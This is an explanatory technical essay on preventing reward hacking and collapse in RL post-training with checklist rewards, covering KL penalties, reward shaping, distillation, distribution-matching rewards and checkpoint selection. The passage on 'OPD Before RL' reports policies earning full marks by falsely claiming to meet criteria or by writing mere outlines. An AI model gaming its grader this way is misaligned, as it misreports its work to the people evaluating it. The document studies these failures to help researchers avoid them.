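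The number of criteria does not seem to be the main problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues' attacks and repairs improved the checklists while raising the average number of criteria only from 4.36 to 4.66 in one set of prompts, so most revisions must have replaced or sharpened existing criteria. How a requirement enters the reward can matter more than its wording. *Eat Your Precision* tested two ways of requiring that content be necessary and correct. When these requirements were two extra lines on the checklist, the resulting policy won 4.3% of medical comparisons. When a judge applied them to every sentence and the reward used the share that passed, the resulting policy won 44.0%.

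When a criterion is introduced during training also matters. Fan and Yoon retrained a model from the start with MetaRubric's final checklist, which they kept fixed. The model scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge. A checklist that corrected one policy's late mistakes may be of little use to a policy that has not made them yet. These were single runs, but they suggest that a repaired checklist may not work as well in the next training run.

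A developer can test a new criterion like the old ones, by looking for the simplest reply that satisfies it. If a customer would also accept that reply, the criterion works. Repeating the deletion audit and the attack after each revision will show whether the gap has closed or moved. The firm also needs some measures that never enter the reward, such as customers' preferences, a held-out set of criteria and MAUVE. If it turns one of these into a reward, it will need a replacement.

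Even a complete checklist with a perfect judge scores replies one at a time, so it cannot make the policy vary its replies as the staff would. To get that variation, the firm needs a KL penalty towards a model that already writes like its staff, or rewards computed over many outputs.

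## Keeping the policy close to the target distribution

A developer can also change the training without changing the checklist. The best-known way is to strengthen the KL penalty, which requires choosing a value for its coefficient, β.

### Choosing β

Developers often try values of β that are a factor of ten apart. The PPO baseline in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) used 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. If the support firm used that grid and its policy could change only reply length, the best policy would give 9.6% short replies at β = 0.1 and 98.3% at β = 0.01. The firm would then need a second, finer sweep between those two values.

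It also needs to measure the right divergence. PPO and GRPO penalise the *reverse* KL divergence, an average over replies that the policy writes. The *forward* KL divergence is an average over replies that the reference model writes:

$$\text{reverse: }\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big],\qquad \text{forward: }\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\Big].$$

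Suppose again that 5% of the reference model's replies are short, and count only the two kinds of reply, short and full.

| Policy's share of short replies | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (same as reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 98% | 2.84 | 3.52 |
| 99.9% | 2.98 | 6.36 |
| 99.9999% | 3.00 | 12.93 |

Reverse KL levels off at −ln 0.05, or about 3, when the policy writes only short replies, because the reference model also writes short replies 5% of the time. Forward KL keeps growing as full replies disappear, so it is the better measure of lost variety.

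Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, measured both. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty, until just before its accuracy on held-out problems began to fall. They then resumed training from that checkpoint, used it as the reference model, and tried β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The three smaller values only delayed the fall in accuracy, while β = 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. After 100 steps, a larger β had cut reverse KL drastically but forward KL much more slowly. A developer who watches only the penalised divergence could therefore conclude that a stronger penalty has solved the problem when the policy is still losing kinds of answer. (Outputs grew longer during the original training, so this is evidence about lost variety, not about short text.)

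Dymetman found the same pattern in his three-symbol example with eight random reference models. At β = 0.02, the trained policies passed 99.6% of the time on average, but their forward KL from the filtered model was 5.86, compared with 0.95 for the closest policy of the same kind.

Forward KL takes little compute to track. The firm can save a few hundred of the reference model's replies and their log-probabilities, then compute each checkpoint's log-probabilities for the same texts. It can also score held-out staff replies with each checkpoint. The staff's distribution is unknown but fixed, so the rise in average −log π(*y*) on their replies between two checkpoints estimates the rise in forward KL from the staff's writing, without embeddings or clusters.

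Penalising forward KL directly would also change the best policy. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-R(y)},$$

where λ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the support firm's reward gap of 0.07, β = 0.01 gives 87% short replies instead of 98.3%. At β = 0.001, full replies keep a share of 1.4%, whereas under reverse KL they had about 10⁻²⁹. That is an improvement, but most replies are still short. Huang, Xu and Li likewise conclude that forward KL cannot withstand large rewards. In mathematics, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results from reverse KL with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept more randomness than the task needed. Support replies may benefit from more variety than mathematics does, but nobody seems to have compared the two penalties on them.

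*ARMOR* drops the penalty and adds one correct response from the reference model to every group. It also optimises a mixture of the policy and the reference model. With both changes, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 45.8%. Training was stable with the added response alone, but not with the mixture alone. The firm could add a full passing reply in the same way, but it would have to do so early, because the method discards any prompt for which all the policy's own responses get the same score. That would happen once every reply is a short one that scores 5/5.

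If replies get shorter as β rises, PPO's per-token penalty may be the cause. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) notes that this penalty could stop a model from learning to write long responses. A sweep should therefore record the length distribution, both divergences, the checklist score before the penalty, MAUVE, and a comparison by a judge that doesn't see the checklist for every β.

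### Bounding the reward

PPO may go wrong because some rewards are too large. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested this with Gemma2-2B, about 33,000 training examples and a learned reward model whose scores had no upper limit. They gave PPO either the raw score or a transformed one. Their own method, PAR, compares the score *r* with the scores of *M* responses from the reference model:

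$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}}^m)}}.$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. It rises fastest when the policy is about as good as the reference model and flattens out at high scores. After each policy had trained on the data once, DeepSeek-V3 compared its answers with those of the model before PPO. The win rates below are adjusted for length.

| Reward given to PPO | Win rate | Average length |
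|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping may have failed because its limits move up as the policy's scores rise. In separate runs, a fixed ceiling on the reward helped, and so did raising β from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowered the reward model's score but raised the win rate. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make estimation harder for the value model, which leads to erratic policy updates. PAR helped less under GRPO, which has no value model, and this fits their explanation. PAR also made little difference with Qwen3-4B-Base, and in general it did more to keep later checkpoints from getting worse than to improve the best one.

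A checklist score already lies between 0 and 1, so the support firm's reward is bounded, which is the main protection. Applying PAR would mostly rescale that reward. The PAR curve's slope is at most 1/4, so the gap of 0.07 between short and full replies would shrink to about 0.018. At β = 0.01, the best policy that can change only length would then write 23% short replies instead of 98.3%, but raising β to 0.04 would have the same effect. Under GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would largely undo the rescaling.

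A ceiling on the score would narrow the gap more. If the firm capped the score at 0.8, a reply with one fault would score as much as a perfect one, and the gap would fall to 0.012. But the policy could then leave out the next step without lowering its score. A ceiling is reasonable only if the firm can do without the criteria that the policy may skip.

### Starting from a better model

The starting model is usually also the reference model, so its tendencies affect both which outputs the policy samples and which outputs the penalty favors. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for GRPO on checklists. In both, only the teacher, a stronger model than the student, was given the checklist for each prompt.

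The first method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the teacher wrote complete answers and the student learned to reproduce them. The second was *on-policy distillation*, in which the student wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position. Both students then went through the same reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the judge and β = 0.001.

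After 600 training steps on science questions, a keyword search flagged responses containing claims that they were correct or met the criteria. Wang, Shi and colleagues had the same judge regrade these responses, this time with instructions to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each criterion.

| Preparation | Responses flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
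| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

One fine-tuned model's response got full marks by claiming to contain the required derivation and to be at least 7,000 words long. In 41.2% of that model's groups of eight responses, every response got full marks, so the checklist no longer gave the policy anything to learn from in those groups.

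The teacher's instructions may explain part of the difference, because they told it to maximise the score without mentioning the checklist. Its answers may have included claims of compliance, which the student copied and reinforcement learning then amplified. But the problem persisted in a run without that instruction. The policy began to write outlines of answers, with lines telling the reader to discuss or provide something, and the score fell from 0.677 to 0.362 after regrading.

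The gap between the two methods was much smaller in the paper's main comparison, where GPT-4o-mini graded held-out answers and also ignored unsupported claims. Distillation scored 0.735 and the other method 0.682 with a 3-billion-parameter student, and 0.829 and 0.815 with a 7-billion-parameter one. The choice of starting model clearly mattered, but the size of its effect depends on the run and on how late in training it is measured.

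These results are a reason not to fine-tune on examples that a model was asked to write to pass the checklist. They don't count against using real staff replies, which nobody wrote for that purpose. If the model-written examples raised the starting share of short replies from 5% to 30%, the share at β = 0.1 under the best policy that can change only length would rise from 9.6% to 46%. A low starting share also gives limited protection when β is small. Even if only 0.5% of replies were short at first, β = 0.01 would bring the share to 85%.

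Supervised fine-tuning on staff replies minimises forward KL from the staff's writing, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, so it penalises a model for missing any kind of reply that staff write. The textbook adds that this can pull the model away from skills it already had, and that reinforcement learning tends to disturb them less. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) adds a second loss to ordinary fine-tuning that compares the average embedding of the model's own completions with that of the real ones for each context. If the embedding captures enough about the text, this loss is zero only when the two distributions match; otherwise, the averages could agree while the texts differ.

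### Rewarding the distribution

MAUVE measures distance from the staff's writing, but it is hard to use as a reward because it gives one score to a whole sample and does not show which replies raised or lowered it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) proves that giving that score to every reply in a GRPO group makes all the advantages zero. PPO does not centre scores within a group, so a shared score could in principle provide a training signal, but one reply in a batch of 512 changes MAUVE far less than random variation does.

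*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) solves this by sorting responses into categories and deriving each category's reward from how the divergence would change if the policy wrote slightly more responses of that kind. Let *P* be a category's target share and *Q* its share among the policy's responses. In the support example, 5% of the staff's replies are short and 95% are full, while a collapsed policy writes 98% short replies and 2% full ones.

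| Divergence to reduce | Reward | Short reply | Full reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | $P-Q$ | −0.93 | +0.93 |
| Forward KL | $P/Q-1$ | −0.95 | +46.5 |
| Reverse KL | $\log(P/Q)$ | −2.98 | +3.86 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12\log\frac{(P+Q)/2}{Q}$ | −0.32 | +1.59 |

The rewards shrink as the policy approaches the target and change sign if it overshoots. For reverse KL they go as follows:

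| Policy's share of short replies | Short reply | Full reply |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | −2.98 | +3.86 |
| 50% | −2.30 | +0.64 |
| 10% | −0.69 | +0.05 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | +0.92 | −0.03 |

A fixed bonus for full replies has no such balance point. Sinha and colleagues suggest dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, which also prevents collapse. However, this makes each reply type's share proportional to its reward, so scores of 0.965 for short replies and 0.895 for full ones would push the policy toward 52% short replies. The firm wants 5%, so it has to specify that target.

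Kulkarni and colleagues either add the reverse-KL term to the task reward or use it to adjust the reward of correct responses only. Suppose the firm gives the checklist a weight of 0.9 and the reverse-KL term a weight of 0.1, with no other penalty. The two terms balance when 9% of replies are short. This is the KL-penalised optimum with β = 0.1/0.9, but with the staff's proportions in place of the reference model's.

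Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO to spread its answers over five languages. Training on correctness alone concentrated the answers in Chinese on one set of mathematics problems, in Spanish on another and in Python on programming tasks. Adding the distribution term brought the shares close to an even split on all three, but lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points. Reverse KL gave the closest match in five of six settings, but forward KL matched more closely when there was no task reward.

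Small groups are a bigger problem for the support firm than they were for five equally common languages. Kulkarni and colleagues estimated *Q* from 16 responses in these runs. One short reply in 16 is 6.25%, which is above the firm's 5% target. Every short reply would lose points, even if the policy wrote them at exactly the right rate, so the policy would learn to stop writing them. Pooling the counts over many prompts, which the paper also describes, avoids this. However, the policy could then reach 5% by answering the wrong messages briefly, so the firm could set separate targets for simple and complicated messages.

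The method can't reward a category that never appears. If 0.1% of replies are full, only 1.6% of groups of 16 contain one. When every response in a group belongs to the same category, the distribution term is constant and has no effect in GRPO. Kulkarni and colleagues saw some wanted categories fall below 2% even after fine-tuning the model to produce all five. The firm should therefore use the term from the start rather than add it later to rescue a collapsed policy.

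A bigger risk is that the categories measure the wrong thing. If they record only length, a bare reply padded with polite sentences would earn the +3.86 meant for a full reply, and the shares could still match the staff's exactly. Categories that record content as well as length, such as whether the reply gives the cause and the refund, would be harder to satisfy with padding.

The firm could also use MAUVE's clusters as categories, after smoothing the target so that clusters with no staff replies don't produce infinite penalties. *Sample What You Say* uses *maximum mean discrepancy*, which needs no categories and is the kind of distance CHORD is based on. Each response's score is its average similarity to the target sample minus its average similarity to the policy's own sample, so a copy of the policy's favourite template scores badly. With either method, the firm would need a different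 embedding model for its evaluation.

The one experiment here that combines PPO with an embedding-based term is by Tong (2025), in *Manifold Percolation*. The term compares how spread out two batches of text are. It sorts the distances between pairs of generated texts, does the same for reference texts, and penalises the differences:

$$\mathcal L=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big(d^{\text{policy}}_{(k)}-d^{\text{ref}}_{(k)}\big)^2.$$

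If the policy writes the same reply every time, the distances between its replies are all zero and the penalty is large. Tong trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to write positive film reviews. He tracked the distance at which linking neighbouring texts connects half of them in one cluster, relative to the same distance for the starting model. After 300 steps, this measure had changed by −2.15 under ordinary PPO, a sign of shrinking variety, and by +0.13 with the penalty. Ordinary PPO earned a higher reward, but its sample review broke down into repeated letters, while the sample from the model trained with the penalty stayed coherent.

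That comparison rests on one published sample from each policy, and the failure was repetition rather than brevity. The term also measures only how far apart the texts are from one another. If a policy wrote varied replies about the wrong subject, they could be as far apart as the staff's replies and receive no penalty. The term may help against templates, but the firm would need something else to keep the replies close to the target distribution.

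### Deciding when to stop

All these methods can fail late in training, so the firm should save checkpoints throughout and choose among them afterwards. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, advises against ever choosing a checkpoint by its training reward. In one of his runs, a search agent's reward held steady at 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, found that a plateau in the PAR reward was a practical signal to stop, because the win rate was still high then. A checklist score is less reliable because it also levels off when bare replies have taken over. A plateau in that score is a reason to examine the policy, but it doesn't show which checkpoint is best.

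Small evaluation sets can also give misleading scores. Verma calculates that an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of 16.3 percentage points with 36 examples and 4.4 with 500. One of his checkpoints scored 66.7% on the small set and 55.6% on the large one. He recommends about 500 examples for choosing a checkpoint. In his runs, the reward lagged 50 to 100 steps behind the model's real ability, so a few flat or falling steps are not a good reason to end training.

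The firm should write down its rule before it sees any results. Otherwise it can always find a measure on which its favourite checkpoint wins. The rule might be:

1. Reject any checkpoint whose MAUVE on full replies is more than 0.05 below the reference model's, or whose median length is under six sentences.
2. Of the rest, take the one whose replies a checklist-free judge most often prefers to the reference model's.
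3. If two are within three percentage points, take the earlier one.

Here is how it would work on an invented run with 500 held-out messages:

| Step | Checklist score | Median sentences | Reverse KL | Forward KL | MAUVE | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.88 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | – |
| 100 | 0.92 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 55% |
| 200 | 0.95 | 8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.85 | 62% |
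| 300 | 0.96 | 6 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0.71 | 63% |
| 400 | 0.97 | 3 | 3.1 | 9.6 | 0.08 | 22% |

Selecting by checklist score would give step 400, the worst policy in the table. Selecting by the judge alone would give step 300, though its lead is well within the noise. The rule gives step 200. It does not use the divergences, but forward KL nearly triples between steps 200 and 300, before the replies become very short, and that rise would be a signal for the firm to start reading samples. The self-internalisation gap could give a similar warning if the training judge is at fault.

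If the firm cares more about customers' preferences than about sounding like its staff, it should leave out the MAUVE limit, but it has to decide that beforehand as well. It should also test the chosen checkpoint once on fresh messages, because the winner of several noisy comparisons is usually a little worse than it looked.

Comparing two values of β takes more work than choosing a checkpoint, since each run depends partly on its random seed. Verma observed a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs per setting, which few firms will pay for. A handful of runs is enough to identify a β that causes collapse, but not to rank two that both work. If no checkpoint from any of these runs passes the rule, the firm should keep using the reference model until it has found the cause.
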